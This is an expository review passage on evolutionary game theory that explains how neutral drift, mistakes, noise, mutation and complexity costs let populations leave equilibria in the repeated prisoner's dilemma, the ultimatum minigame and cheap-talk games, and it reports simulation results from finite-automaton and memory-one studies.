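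This separates harmless drift from harmful drift. When drift is harmless, a population can leave the tie only if some mutant spreads against selection. The probability of such a takeover falls roughly exponentially with population size, whereas the probability of a neutral takeover falls only as $1/N$. In the Moran process, a mutant with a constant fitness disadvantage of 1% takes over a population of 512 about once in 17,000 attempts, and a population of 1,024 about once in 2.9 million.

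A strategy that resists each mutant separately can still be replaced through a sequence of mutants. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) defines a resident strategy as evolutionarily robust against a mutant if the mutant replaces it with probability at most $1/N$. TFT meets this condition against ALLC, whose probability is exactly $1/N$, and against ALLD, whose probability is far lower. But ALLC can still replace TFT by neutral drift, after which ALLD can invade. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) criticises the one-mutant test on similar grounds. In its simulations with continuing mutation, other strategies eventually replaced a strategy that had passed the test.

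Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and a Refinement of the Neutral Stability Criterion*, proposed a different way to rank tied strategies. He calls a neutrally stable strategy (NSS) ascending if, compared with each of its neutral mutants, it earns at least as much against every opponent and more against at least one. An NSS is eroding if one of its neutral mutants has this advantage over it. These labels do not indicate the risk of indirect invasion. Among TFT, ALLC and ALLD, TFT is ascending because it does better than ALLC against defectors, yet drift can still lead the population to ALLD. In Torstensson's example, with payoff rows (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the second strategy is eroding, but drift between the first and second is harmless because the third earns nothing against either.

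### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Axelrod and Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit-for-tat (TFT) is evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that does not randomise, is evolutionarily stable.

Part of the disagreement concerns the definition of stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the competing conditions. Axelrod's is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, which TFT satisfies in long enough games. Maynard Smith's is the usual test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). No pure strategy passes it here, because there is always another strategy that differs from it only in situations that never arise. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) credits this observation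 to Selten and Hammerstein (1984).

Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition allows such ties but requires the tied mutant to do no better than the resident against any third strategy. TFT fails this requirement when the tied mutant is ALLC and the third strategy is STFT. Against STFT, ALLC earns 2.25, because its opponent cooperates from the second round on. TFT earns only 1.71, because the two players take turns defecting throughout the game. While a few STFT players are present, selection favours ALLC over TFT, so mutation can raise the share of ALLC without drift.

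Neutral stability is far easier to achieve. The folk theorem, which *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) summarises, guarantees equilibria at every level of cooperation that gives each player at least the payoff for mutual defection. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, showed that the game also has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, ranging from full defection to full cooperation.

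A neutrally stable strategy is easy to construct. One example cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and defects forever if its opponent ever departs from this pattern. Two such players earn 2.14 per round. An opponent who defects in the first round gets 4 once and 1 from then on, an average of 1.75, and every other departure also lowers the opponent's payoff. A mutant that keeps to the pattern earns 2.14 against both the resident and itself, so it only ties with the resident. Many other patterns work equally well.

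The result on indirect invasion first appeared in a 2006 discussion paper by van Veelen. In 2016, García and van Veelen published a theorem that in repeated games with a conflict between individual and collective interests, every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion if the continuation probability is high enough.

The main idea of the proof for pure strategies is that two copies of the same strategy make the same move in every round, so a match between them is a fixed sequence of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

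Suppose first that the residents' sequence contains some cooperation, and let the neutral mutant play that sequence whatever its opponent does. Its matches with residents and with other mutants are the same as matches between residents, so it ties with them. But it never retaliates, so ALLD earns 4 against it in every round where a resident would earn 3, and 1 in the remaining rounds, as a resident would. ALLD therefore has an advantage if the mutant becomes common enough. When the resident is TFT, this mutant is ALLC.

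If the residents always defect, the neutral mutant also defects, except that from the second round on it cooperates with anyone who cooperated in the first. Residents never cooperate, so the mutant earns the same payoff as they do. A newcomer that always cooperates earns 0 against this mutant in the first round and 3 in each later round. With continuation probability $\delta$, its average payoff per round is $3\delta$, which exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 if $\delta$ is above 1/3. When $\delta$ is lower, the expected number of later rounds is too small to make up for the loss in the first.

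The theorem also covers populations that mix finitely many strategies. That part of the proof is harder because residents of different types can play different sequences against each other, so a mutant that plays one fixed sequence may no longer tie.

All of this assumes that mutation can produce any strategy, meaning any rule that assigns a move to each possible history of play. If TFT and ALLD were the only strategies, TFT would be an ESS. The full set is not necessary, however, because García and van Veelen showed that finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states, can approximate every deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

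García and Traulsen warn that hand-picked lists of strategies can mislead. The list of TFT, ALLC and ALLD contains two cooperative strategies and one that defects, and using it leads to an overestimate of cooperation compared with using all strategies that respond to the opponent's last move. Cooperation that is stable among the strategies on a list can break down if mutation produces a strategy outside it.

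The proof also requires that players never make mistakes. Each neutral mutant behaves differently from the residents only after events that never happen among the residents. If players sometimes defect by accident, those events happen and the differences affect payoffs. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* notes that a simple strategy, which repeats its last move if the payoff was high and switches otherwise, can then be evolutionarily stable if errors are rare enough and cooperation is valuable enough. A small payoff penalty for complicated strategies also breaks the ties in payoff between mutants and residents.

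### Reputation instead of memory

Drift can also undermine cooperation based on reputation, even when players do make errors. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) analyse a population in which randomly chosen donors decide whether to pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. Each player privately regards every other player as good or bad and can use that opinion to decide whether to help them. Under solitary observation, only one player, chosen at random each time, sees the donor's decision and updates their opinion of the donor, sometimes mistakenly. As a result, different players' opinions of the same person are statistically independent.

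Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad, and Charlie is watching. Charlie's opinion of Bob is independent of Alice's, so to him Alice looks like someone who helps at random with a certain probability. All residents look this way to each other, so they cannot distinguish another resident from a mutant who really helps at random at the same rate. The mutant earns exactly what the residents earn, however common it becomes, so conditional cooperators cannot keep it out.

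The random helpers also weaken the incentive to cooperate. Let $P_b$ be the increase in the probability of receiving help from a resident when a player goes from never helping to always helping. If random helpers have share $m$ of the population, Murase and Hilbe's equations imply that a rare player who never helps earns more than the residents whenever

$$(1-m)\,bP_b < c.$$

The left side is the expected reward for helping, which only the remaining conditional cooperators provide. Without random helpers, unconditional cooperation is the best reply if $bP_b > c$, and unconditional defection is the best reply if $bP_b < c$. Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium only if $bP_b = c$, in which case every strategy earns the same payoff. Any positive share of random helpers then gives defectors an advantage. With $c = 1$ and residents who help 90% of the time, a defector earns 0.18 more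 per round than a resident when the share of random helpers is 20%.

The neutrality argument depends only on opinions being independent, so it also applies to more elaborate reputations and rules of judgement. It covers populations with at most two strategies. Murase and Hilbe leave open the possibility that a mixture of several strategies could resist.

### How often a population finds a way out

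These paths may still be too slow or too unlikely to matter, because García and van Veelen's theorem guarantees that a path exists but puts no lower bound on its probability. In an earlier version, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, van Veelen and Garcia (2010) acknowledge that the paths "could still be rare compared to the size of the strategy space", and they rely on simulations to argue that mutation does find them.

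The drift calculation answers part of the objection. Suppose that each individual produces an ALLC mutant with probability $u$ per generation. The population then produces $Nu$ of them, and each has a chance of $1/(sN)$ of reaching share $s$. If new mutants are rare enough to drift one at a time, the number of successful crossings per generation is

$$Nu \times \frac{1}{sN} = \frac{u}{s}.$$

The population size cancels because, in a larger population, each neutral mutant is less likely to cross but more of them arise. With $s = 5/9$ and $u = 0.0001$, a crossing starts about once in 5,600 generations. If only one mutation in a hundred produces a suitable neutral mutant, the wait is a hundred times longer. The theorem does not determine $u$, which depends entirely on how new strategies arise.

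The second mutant does not have to arrive at exactly the right moment. Once ALLC has reached 5/9 of the population, it replaces TFT completely with probability 5/9, by the same argument as before. The population then stays vulnerable until another mutant succeeds. A TFT mutant could drift back in, but in a population of 512 a new ALLD mutant is more than two hundred times as likely to spread as a new TFT mutant is to take over.

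The objection is stronger for short runs in large populations. In a population of a million, a neutral mutant that eventually reaches 5/9 takes about 700,000 generations to get there. Over a thousand generations, an even mix of TFT and ALLC typically shifts by less than two percentage points, so the replicator equation's prediction of no movement is nearly correct on that time scale.

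## Small pressures that decide where a tied population goes

Payoffs are equal along a tie, so any other systematic force acts unopposed there, however weak it is. Mutation may produce one strategy more often than another, players may make mistakes, or a complicated strategy may take slightly more effort to carry out than a simple one. A learning algorithm can also add a force, such as a bonus for random behaviour.

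Population size determines whether such a pressure matters more than chance. Suppose tit-for-tat (TFT) and unconditional cooperation (ALLC) have equal shares, and a penalty lowers TFT's fitness by 0.1%. In a Wright–Fisher population of 100,000, the penalty and chance each shift the shares by about one percentage point over 40 generations, and after that the penalty has the larger effect. In a population of 1,000, chance has the larger effect for thousands of generations, which is long enough for one of the strategies to disappear.

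Binmore and Samuelson (1999) developed a general theory of these pressures in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*. They observe that the equations for learning typically have connected sets of rest points, made up of Nash equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise. Small perturbations can determine whether such a set is stable, so Binmore and Samuelson argue that a model should include them. They call the perturbations "drift", although these have a direction, unlike the chance changes in a finite population.

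### The ultimatum minigame

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) analyses a version with two possible offers and separate populations of proposers and responders. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell.

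| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let $x$ be the share of proposers who make fair offers and $y$ the share of responders who would accept a low one. A fair offer pays the proposer 2 and a low offer pays $3y$ on average, so fair offers are a best reply as long as at least a third of responders would refuse a low one. Responders who would accept low offers earn $1-x$ more than those who would refuse them, a difference that is zero when all offers are fair. The states in which all offers are fair and at least a third of responders would refuse a low one therefore form a neutral set of Nash equilibria, along which the share of refusers can drift.

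In another equilibrium, all offers are low and every responder accepts. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is a best reply in every situation, including those that never occur. Refusing a low offer fails this test because the responder gives up a payoff of 1.

To find out which outcome survives, Gale and colleagues added noise. In each population, a small fraction of players ignore payoffs, perhaps because they confuse this game with another, and pick one of their two options at random. With noise levels $\eta_P$ for proposers and $\eta_R$ for responders, the equations for small noise are

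$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2-3y) + \eta_P(\tfrac12 - x)$$

$$\dot{y} = y(1-y)(1-x) + \eta_R(\tfrac12 - y).$$

The responders' noise pulls them towards an even split between accepting and refusing, and that much refusal keeps fair offers profitable. The proposers' noise produces occasional low offers. Responders earn less by refusing these than by accepting them, so they learn to accept.

Near the neutral set, the share of low offers settles at about $\eta_P/[2(2-3y)]$. Substituting this into the second equation shows that the two pressures on responders balance when

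$$\frac{\eta_R}{\eta_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}.$$

For $y$ between one half and two thirds, the right side is never below $3 + 2\sqrt2$, or about 5.8. Fair offers can therefore survive only if responders are at least 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. Above that ratio there are two balance points, one stable and one unstable:

| Responder noise ÷ proposer noise | Stable share of refusers | Fair offers collapse if refusers fall below |
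|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | always collapse |
| 5 | none | always collapse |
| 6 | 43% | 40% |
| 10 | 47% | 36% |
| 50 | 49% | 34% |

Where the populations end up depends only on the ratio of their noise levels, but how fast they get there depends on the absolute level. If both populations have noise of 0.1% and half of the responders would refuse at the start, the share of refusers takes roughly 400 units of time to fall to a third. With noise of 0.01%, it takes about ten times as long.

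Whether fair offers survive also depends on the kind of noise. If a low offer that the responder accepts paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, fair offers would survive only if at least 60% of responders refused low ones. Noise that split responders evenly could not sustain that level, whatever the ratio, but noise that mostly produced refusers could.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders are probably noisier than proposers, because people make more mistakes when little is at stake. When nearly all offers are fair, a responder loses almost nothing by having the wrong plan for low offers, whereas a proposer who makes a low offer to an evenly split population averages a payoff of 1.5 instead of 2. They model this by making each population's noise fall as the gap between its best and worst payoffs grows. In the minigame, fair offers can then survive even as the noise approaches zero.

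### Comparison with the laboratory

*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* also simulates a fuller game with 40 units to divide and whole-number offers from 1 to 40. With 1% noise among proposers, the usual offer ended at 9 if responders had 10% noise, 7 if they had 1%, 3 if they had 0.1%, and 1 if they had 0.01%. The ratio still matters, but there is no sharp threshold at 5.8. One reason is that neighbouring offers differ so little. An offer of 9 leaves the proposer 31 units and an offer of 8 leaves 32, so lowering the offer from 9 to 8 reduces the proposer's average payoff if more than one responder in 32 refuses 8. The paper therefore argues that the minigame is more useful when analysts relate it explicitly to the full game.

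Some of these populations seemed to have settled long before they did. With 1% noise among proposers and 0.01% among responders, the usual offer quickly reached 9 and stayed there for a while, but later fell to 1.

Laboratory players are more generous than the simulated ones. In the first ultimatum experiment, published by Güth and colleagues in 1982, the most common offer was half the money, and responders often refused much lower offers. In the model, the usual offer is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and responders almost never refuse. Even when 95% of the noise went to offers and demands of 20, an even split, the result hardly changed, because a responder who insists on 20 loses too much when the usual offer is 9.

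Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power, and that experiments end before learning is complete. If so, the model explains why offers need not fall to the minimum but doesn't predict the offers people make. Uriarte (2003), in *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, similarly complains that Binmore and Samuelson's approach gives little insight into what perturbations to expect.

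The model does better at explaining why experiments on the Best Shot game and the ultimatum game came out differently. In the Best Shot game, one contribution to a shared good is enough, and whoever makes it gets 0.4 while the other player gets 3.7. If neither contributes, both get nothing. The first mover should contribute only if at least 89% of second movers would refuse to. Noise that splits second movers evenly cannot keep refusal that common, so the model predicts that the first mover will leave the contribution to the second. Prasnikar and Roth's Best Shot experiments fit this prediction, but their ultimatum experiments did not produce the corresponding outcome. The model accounts for both results without assuming that people care about fairness in only one of the games.

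### Replies that nobody tests

The refusals in the minigame, like TFT's retaliation among cooperators, are responses to a move that nobody makes. Selection does not maintain such responses, just as training does not maintain a neural network's behaviour in states it no longer visits. An equilibrium that depends on these responses lasts only as long as drift leaves enough of them in the population.

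Universal defection can also depend on untested responses. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) studied games with a known number of rounds, where the usual reasoning backwards from the last round leads to defection in every round. They included "Followers", who defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated in that round, and "Convincers", who cooperate in the first two rounds whatever their partner does. Among defectors, a Follower is a neutral mutant, like suspicious tit-for-tat.

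In one ten-round game, each round pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.3 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Against a pure defector, a Convincer earns 0.6 less than a defector would, because it cooperates in two rounds. Against a Follower who would cooperate to the end, a Convincer who defects only in the last round earns 9.5, which is 6.5 more than a defector earns. Convincers can therefore spread once such Followers exceed about 8% of the population. In Lindgren and Verendel's simulations with constant mutation, the population cycled between different mixes of strategies across a large part of the payoff range, even when mutation was very rare. They proved that without Convincers and Followers, universal defection is stable if the mutation rate is low enough.

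### Messages that cost nothing

Drift in untested responses can also help a population. Heller (2013), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, considers a game in which two players each choose action a, b or c. They earn 3 each if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, 1 if both choose c, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each player sends the other a free, non-binding message.

Suppose that everyone plays b and nobody sends a particular message. A newcomer who simply plays a would earn nothing. But the residents' response to the unused message has no effect on their payoffs, so it can drift. If more than two thirds of them would respond to it with a, a newcomer who sends that message and plays a earns more than 2. The message and the better outcome then spread. Newcomers can also spread if residents ignore the message and always play b. They can play b with residents and a with each other,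 which earns them 2 against residents and 3 against other newcomers.

This route is unavailable if residents already use every message. In Heller's example, residents choose a message at random, then play c if both players sent the same message and b if they sent different ones. With four messages, they earn 1.75 on average, well below 3. Every response affects payoffs, so a player who responds differently earns less. The choice of message doesn't drift either, because players who send a more common message match their partners more often, which leads to the poor outcome c. The strategy is an ESS despite its low payoff. Heller notes that with only two actions and enough messages, every evolutionarily stable outcome is close to the best one, but that this isn't guaranteed with three or more actions.

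Demichelis and Weibull argued in 2008 that a slight dislike of lying is enough to rule out such poor outcomes. In their model, some messages promise a particular action, and players choose the more honest of two options with equal payoffs. They therefore can't be indifferent between messages that involve different degrees of lying. Some messages fall out of use, which reopens the route to the better outcome.

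Heller shows that this depends on treating honesty only as a tie-breaker. If each lie instead slightly reduces a player's payoff, players can offset the loss by slightly reducing how often they send the messages that involve more lying. With a penalty of 0.02 per lie, the four messages in his example have frequencies of about 26%, 24%, 25.5% and 24.5%, all four earn 1.74, and the strategy is still an ESS. The population barely moves here because payoff differences oppose the small pressure, which could move a population along a tie.

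### Mutation and cycles

Mutation adds another systematic pressure. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied an infinite population of TFT, ALLC and unconditional defectors (ALLD). They used payoffs of $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, and games so long that the first round has no effect on the average payoff. They subtracted a small cost $k$ per round from TFT's payoff for keeping track of its opponent.

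Without the cost or mutation, nearly every starting point leads to a mix of TFT and ALLC. With any positive cost and no mutation, ALLD eventually takes over. TFT's advantage over ALLC against defectors outweighs its cost only while ALLD's share exceeds $k$. When defectors are rarer than that, ALLC replaces TFT. Once ALLC passes about half of the population, defectors multiply, and TFT then gains on ALLC again. Without mutation, these swings grow until ALLD takes over.

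Mutation can keep the swings within bounds. The population then settles into a limit cycle, a repeating path that attracts nearby paths, unlike the closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors. It always moves from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back towards ALLD. Toupo and colleagues found such cycles for each of the six possible one-way mutations between two strategies, and when every strategy mutates into both others.

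Whether the cycle appears depends on how the cost compares with the mutation rate. If 1% of TFT's offspring become ALLC, the equations imply that the population can remain at a steady mix of 6% ALLD, 48% TFT and 46% ALLC when the cost is below about 0.0018 per round. Above that cost, the mix becomes unstable and the cycle appears. If the cost is too high, the cycle disappears and ALLD takes over. In the first two cases, a population that starts with enough defectors still ends up with only defectors. When all strategies mutate into each other, some combinations of cost and mutation rate lead to the cycle from every starting point.

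Cooperation can be common during a cycle. In one example, where 8% of ALLD's offspring become ALLC and TFT's cost is 0.04, defectors are nearly absent except in brief spikes. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that any pattern of mutation produces cycles for some arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates, but they checked only a few patterns and have not proved it.

### Mistakes

Accidental defections break the tie between TFT and ALLC. Two TFT players respond to a single mistake by taking turns to defect, while ALLC ignores it. With the earlier payoffs ($T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$), a continuation probability of 0.75 and a 1% chance that any move comes out wrong, the payoffs per round are:

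| Payoff to the row strategy | against TFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| ALLC | 2.96 | 2.98 |

Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so a single stable mix with 82% ALLC replaces the line of ties. This is far above the share at which ALLD starts to gain. A rare ALLD player would earn 3.57 in this mix, compared with 2.98 for the residents. Making mistakes rarer slows the population's approach to the stable mix but doesn't protect it from ALLD, because the stable share of ALLC approaches 5/6, or 83%, as the mistake rate approaches zero.

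Mistakes do protect win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS), which starts by cooperating, then repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. After one mistake between two WSLS players, both defect once and then return to cooperation. A WSLS player that defects by accident against ALLC gets a high payoff, so it keeps defecting. With the same payoffs and mistake rate, WSLS players earn 2.95 against each other and ALLC earns only 2.82 against them, so selection removes ALLC.

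Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove a stronger result for very long games with rare mistakes. WSLS can repel any combination of newcomers up to some share of the population, which does not shrink as games become longer and mistakes rarer. ALLD lacks this property, as does any strategy that never forgives a defection. But they cite earlier work showing that many strategies, cooperative or not, can be evolutionarily stable once every situation occurs with some probability, so mistakes do not make WSLS the only stable strategy. They also acknowledge that experiments on repeated games have given WSLS little support.

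The protection is also weak in situations that arise only after several mistakes. If three specific mistakes must coincide and each has a 1% chance, the situation arises about once in a million opportunities. In a population of a thousand, selection on the response to such a rare situation is usually much weaker than random drift.

### Complexity costs

A small penalty for complexity makes defection more stable and retaliatory cooperation less stable. Suppose that each internal state beyond the first slightly lowers a strategy's payoff. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, whereas TFT needs two because it must store whether to cooperate or defect next. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which drifted into a population of defectors in the earlier example, also needs two and now earns less than ALLD. Every other newcomer either has extra states or loses by cooperating, so ALLD becomes an ESS and the population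 can no longer drift out of defection. In a population of TFT, however, ALLC now earns more than TFT, so retaliation disappears faster than it would through drift alone.

Some cooperative strategies avoid this by using all their states in normal play. One is a version of WSLS that defects in the first round. Two such players defect once and then cooperate, for an average payoff of 2.5 per round when there are no mistakes. Neither ALLC nor ALLD can gain against them if the payoff penalty for a second state is below 0.21. But a mutant that defects once and then cooperates unconditionally also has two states, so it ties with the residents and can drift in. Once these mutants exceed 2/9 of the population, ALLD gains, and indirect invasion is possible again.

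Counting complexity differently could remove this mutant or favour it. Dal Bó and Pujals report that in earlier research on complexity costs, the surviving equilibria varied with the type of cost and the definition of equilibrium. When mistakes and complexity costs are both present, which strategies can invade depends on their relative size. In the WSLS population with 1% mistakes, ALLC loses about 0.13 per round by failing to retaliate, so it can invade only if being simpler saves it more than that.

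## Simulations of copied and mutated strategies

García and van Veelen used simulations to check whether random mutation finds the paths out of equilibrium that their theorem guarantees. Their later article *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the simulation design and the algorithms for interpreting the results. The simulated populations repeatedly lose cooperation and regain it. Simulations with smaller sets of strategies can look much more stable, with cooperators in the majority as long as the rules of the game stay fixed.

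### Strategies as finite automata

In García and van Veelen's simulations, each strategy is a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states. In each state it either cooperates or defects, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat (TFT) needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. It starts in the cooperating state, moves to the defecting state if the opponent defects, and returns when the opponent cooperates. The number of states has no upper limit.

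A mutation adds a state, deletes a state, changes the move in a state, or redirects a transition. A series of such changes can turn any automaton into any other. For TFT, there are only six ways to change a single move or transition:

| Change to TFT | Resulting strategy | Payoff in a TFT population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the second state | unconditional cooperation (ALLC) | same as TFT |
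| Stay in the first state after a defection | ALLC | same as TFT |
| Stay in the second state after a cooperation | defects forever after one defection | same as TFT |
| Leave the second state after a defection | answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates | same as TFT |
| Defect in the first state | unconditional defection (ALLD) | lower |
| Leave the first state after a cooperation | cooperates once, then defects against its own kind | lower |

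Four of the six produce neutral mutants, and two of those are ALLC, so this kind of mutation easily produces the first step out of a TFT population.

Every run starts with a population of ALLD. In each generation, individuals pair up at random, and each pair plays one repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.75 and the payoffs used earlier ($T = 4$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$). The Wright–Fisher rule selects parents in proportion to payoff, and each newborn mutates with probability 0.0001. A population of 512 gets a new mutant about every 20 generations, and one of 1,024 about every 10.

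Since each individual plays only one game per generation, individuals whose strategies have equal expected payoffs can earn very different amounts. Two cooperators earn 30 each if their game lasts ten rounds, but 3 each if it ends after one. This random variation in game length raises the variance in the number of offspring from about 1 to $1 + \delta$, or 1.75, so drift runs 1.75 times as fast as in a standard Wright–Fisher population. The faster drift doesn't change an ALLC mutant's chance of reaching five ninths of a population of 512, but mutants that do reach it take roughly 200 generations instead of 360.

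### Labelling each exit

New mutants appear constantly and most soon vanish, so counting every change in the population would capture mostly noise. García and van Veelen's first algorithm filters out this noise.

1. Rank the strategies in the population from most to least common.
2. Find the smallest number of them that together make up at least 90% of the population. If one, two or three are enough, their names in order of frequency are the label for that generation. Any other population goes into a residual class.
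3. Whenever the label changes, check whether the strategy that entered or left had a higher, lower or equal payoff.
4. Start counting at an equilibrium that the population did not reach through a neutral mutant. If one or more neutral mutants follow, and then a mutant with an advantage, count the whole sequence as one indirect invasion. Count any other way out as a different kind of exit.

For example, the label might change from TFT to TFT–ALLC, then to ALLC–TFT, ALLC and finally ALLC–ALLD. This sequence counts as one indirect invasion. The algorithm compares automata in their smallest equivalent form, so two different encodings of ALLD count as the same strategy.

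The 90% threshold is a compromise. If it were so high that a single mutant changed the label, every failed mutant would count as an exit. At 50%, the label could never show a mixture of two strategies. At 90%, the algorithm misses mixtures in which the rarer strategy makes up less than 10% of the population, but it ignores most drift, since only about 2% of neutral mutants in a population of 512 ever reach a 10% share.

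### Finding the best reply to an automaton

The second algorithm tests whether an automaton is a Nash equilibrium. There are infinitely many possible opponents, so it can't try them one by one. But an opponent that knows the automaton needs to keep track only of its current state. Let $V(i)$ be the most that an opponent can earn from state $i$ onwards, on the scale of a single round. Then

$$V(i) = \max_{a}\,\big[(1-\delta)\,\pi(a, m_i) + \delta\,V(n_i(a))\big],$$

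where $m_i$ is the automaton's move in state $i$, $\pi(a,m_i)$ is the opponent's payoff from playing $a$ against it, and $n_i(a)$ is the automaton's next state.

The algorithm solves this by value iteration. It starts with low guesses for all the values, puts them into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeats. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most $\delta$, so the values converge.

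For TFT, the guesses start at zero, so the first repetition ignores future payoffs and favors defection. From the second repetition on, cooperation is the better move in both states. The value of the first state rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.875 and approaches 3, and the value of the second approaches 2.25. An opponent that defects in the first round and then plays optimally earns 1 + 0.75 × 2.25 = 2.6875, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. TFT also earns 3 against itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

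Rounding errors could make two equal payoffs look different, so the program uses the iteration only to find the best reply. It then plays the best reply against the automaton, and the automaton against itself, and compares the payoffs.

The test works only for populations of a single strategy. In a mixed population, a newcomer could be facing any of the automata present, so its best move depends on the play so far.

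### Cycles between equilibria

Average payoffs in these simulations rise and fall as populations move between defection and cooperation. The changes are smoother with 1,024 individuals than with 512. Large populations nevertheless spend almost all their time at Nash equilibria. The measured share of time is a lower bound because the test can't identify mixed equilibria.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also reports the main result of the 2016 study, which is that indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500 individuals, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

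The first step out of a Nash equilibrium must be either neutral or against selection, and the percentages compare these two routes. The theory predicts that the neutral share increases with population size, as it does here, because only moves against selection become rarer in larger populations. A long chain of neutral mutants counts only once, so the counting rule doesn't inflate the result.

These figures show which way populations leave but not how long they take to do so. At this mutation rate, if a third of TFT's mutations produced ALLC, an ALLC mutant whose descendants would grow to five ninths of the population would arise about once every 17,000 generations. Other neutral mutants and subtler defectors shorten the wait, but a short run could still end before the collapse.

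Earlier simulations were often short. Axelrod's 1987 simulation used 20 individuals for 50 to 150 generations and showed some cycles. Fogel's 1993 simulation used populations of 100 automata with at most eight states each. Cooperation emerged from defection, but most runs lasted 200 generations, too short to show whether it would last. Lindgren's 1991 simulation ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed cycles.

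### Three strategies

Cycles also appear with only three strategies. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations of tit-for-tat (TFT), always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) with mutation. The populations moved from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. Although ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, the populations could spend almost all their time at TFT.

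A small calculation shows how a population can spend the most time at a strategy even though it repeatedly leaves it. The population has 20 individuals, the continuation probability is 0.9, and using TFT has no cost. At each step, one individual compares its payoff with another's and copies the other with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is how much more the other earns per round. Mutants are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears.

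| Present population | Mutant that replaces it | Chance that one such mutant takes over | Share of time (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 14% | 24% |
| TFT | ALLC | 5% | 72% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 69% | 5% |

The step from TFT to ALLC is neutral and is the slowest. Selection drives the other two steps, or at least speeds them up once there are a few copies of TFT, so the population passes through ALLD and ALLC more quickly than through TFT.

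This result depends on population size. In a large population, TFT earns less than ALLD until it makes up about 6% of the population, but in a group of 20, one or two copies gained by chance are enough. With 5,000 individuals, the same calculation puts the population at ALLD more than 99.9% of the time. The list contains no neutral mutant of ALLD, so the population can leave defection only through a mutant that selection opposes. Among automata, suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant of ALLD and provides a way out.

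A cycle through these three strategies doesn't prove that drift caused it. García and Traulsen point out that Imhof and colleagues slightly reduced TFT's payoff to account for its complexity, so selection itself favoured ALLC over TFT. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, mistakes also give ALLC an advantage over TFT in a population of 100. A TFT mutant takes over a population of ALLD with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant. ALLC then invades TFT easily, and defectors invade ALLC. García and van Veelen's labels are useful because a graph of average payoffs would look much the same whether drift or selection caused the cycle.

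Drift and selection are also hard to distinguish when a mutant's fitness disadvantage is very small. A mutant whose fitness is 0.01% lower than the residents' takes over a population of 512 only about 5% less often than a neutral one. Van Veelen and García found that indirect invasions through such "almost neutral" mutants remain important when complexity slightly lowers fitness. Some of these invasions lead the population out of full defection, even though ALLD is then evolutionarily stable.

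### Memory-one strategies and robust cooperation

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, used memory-one strategies instead. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For example, $p_{cd}$ is the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its opponent defected. The game has infinitely many rounds, so the first move doesn't matter. Each population had 100 members and followed the copying rule described above, with mutant strategies drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of the four probabilities.

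Stewart and Plotkin look for evolutionarily robust strategies, which are the Nash equilibria when selection is strong. Robust strategies of the same type can replace one another by drift, but selection does not favour their replacement by any outside strategy.

They proved that robust memory-one strategies fall into three main types, which always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two when playing a copy of themselves. Simulated populations spent more than 97% of their time at these types. A fourth type, the equalisers, gives every opponent the same payoff whatever it does. All mutants are neutral in a population of equalisers, so equalisers meet the definition of robustness but have no defence against drift. Populations spent less than 0.01% of their time at this type.

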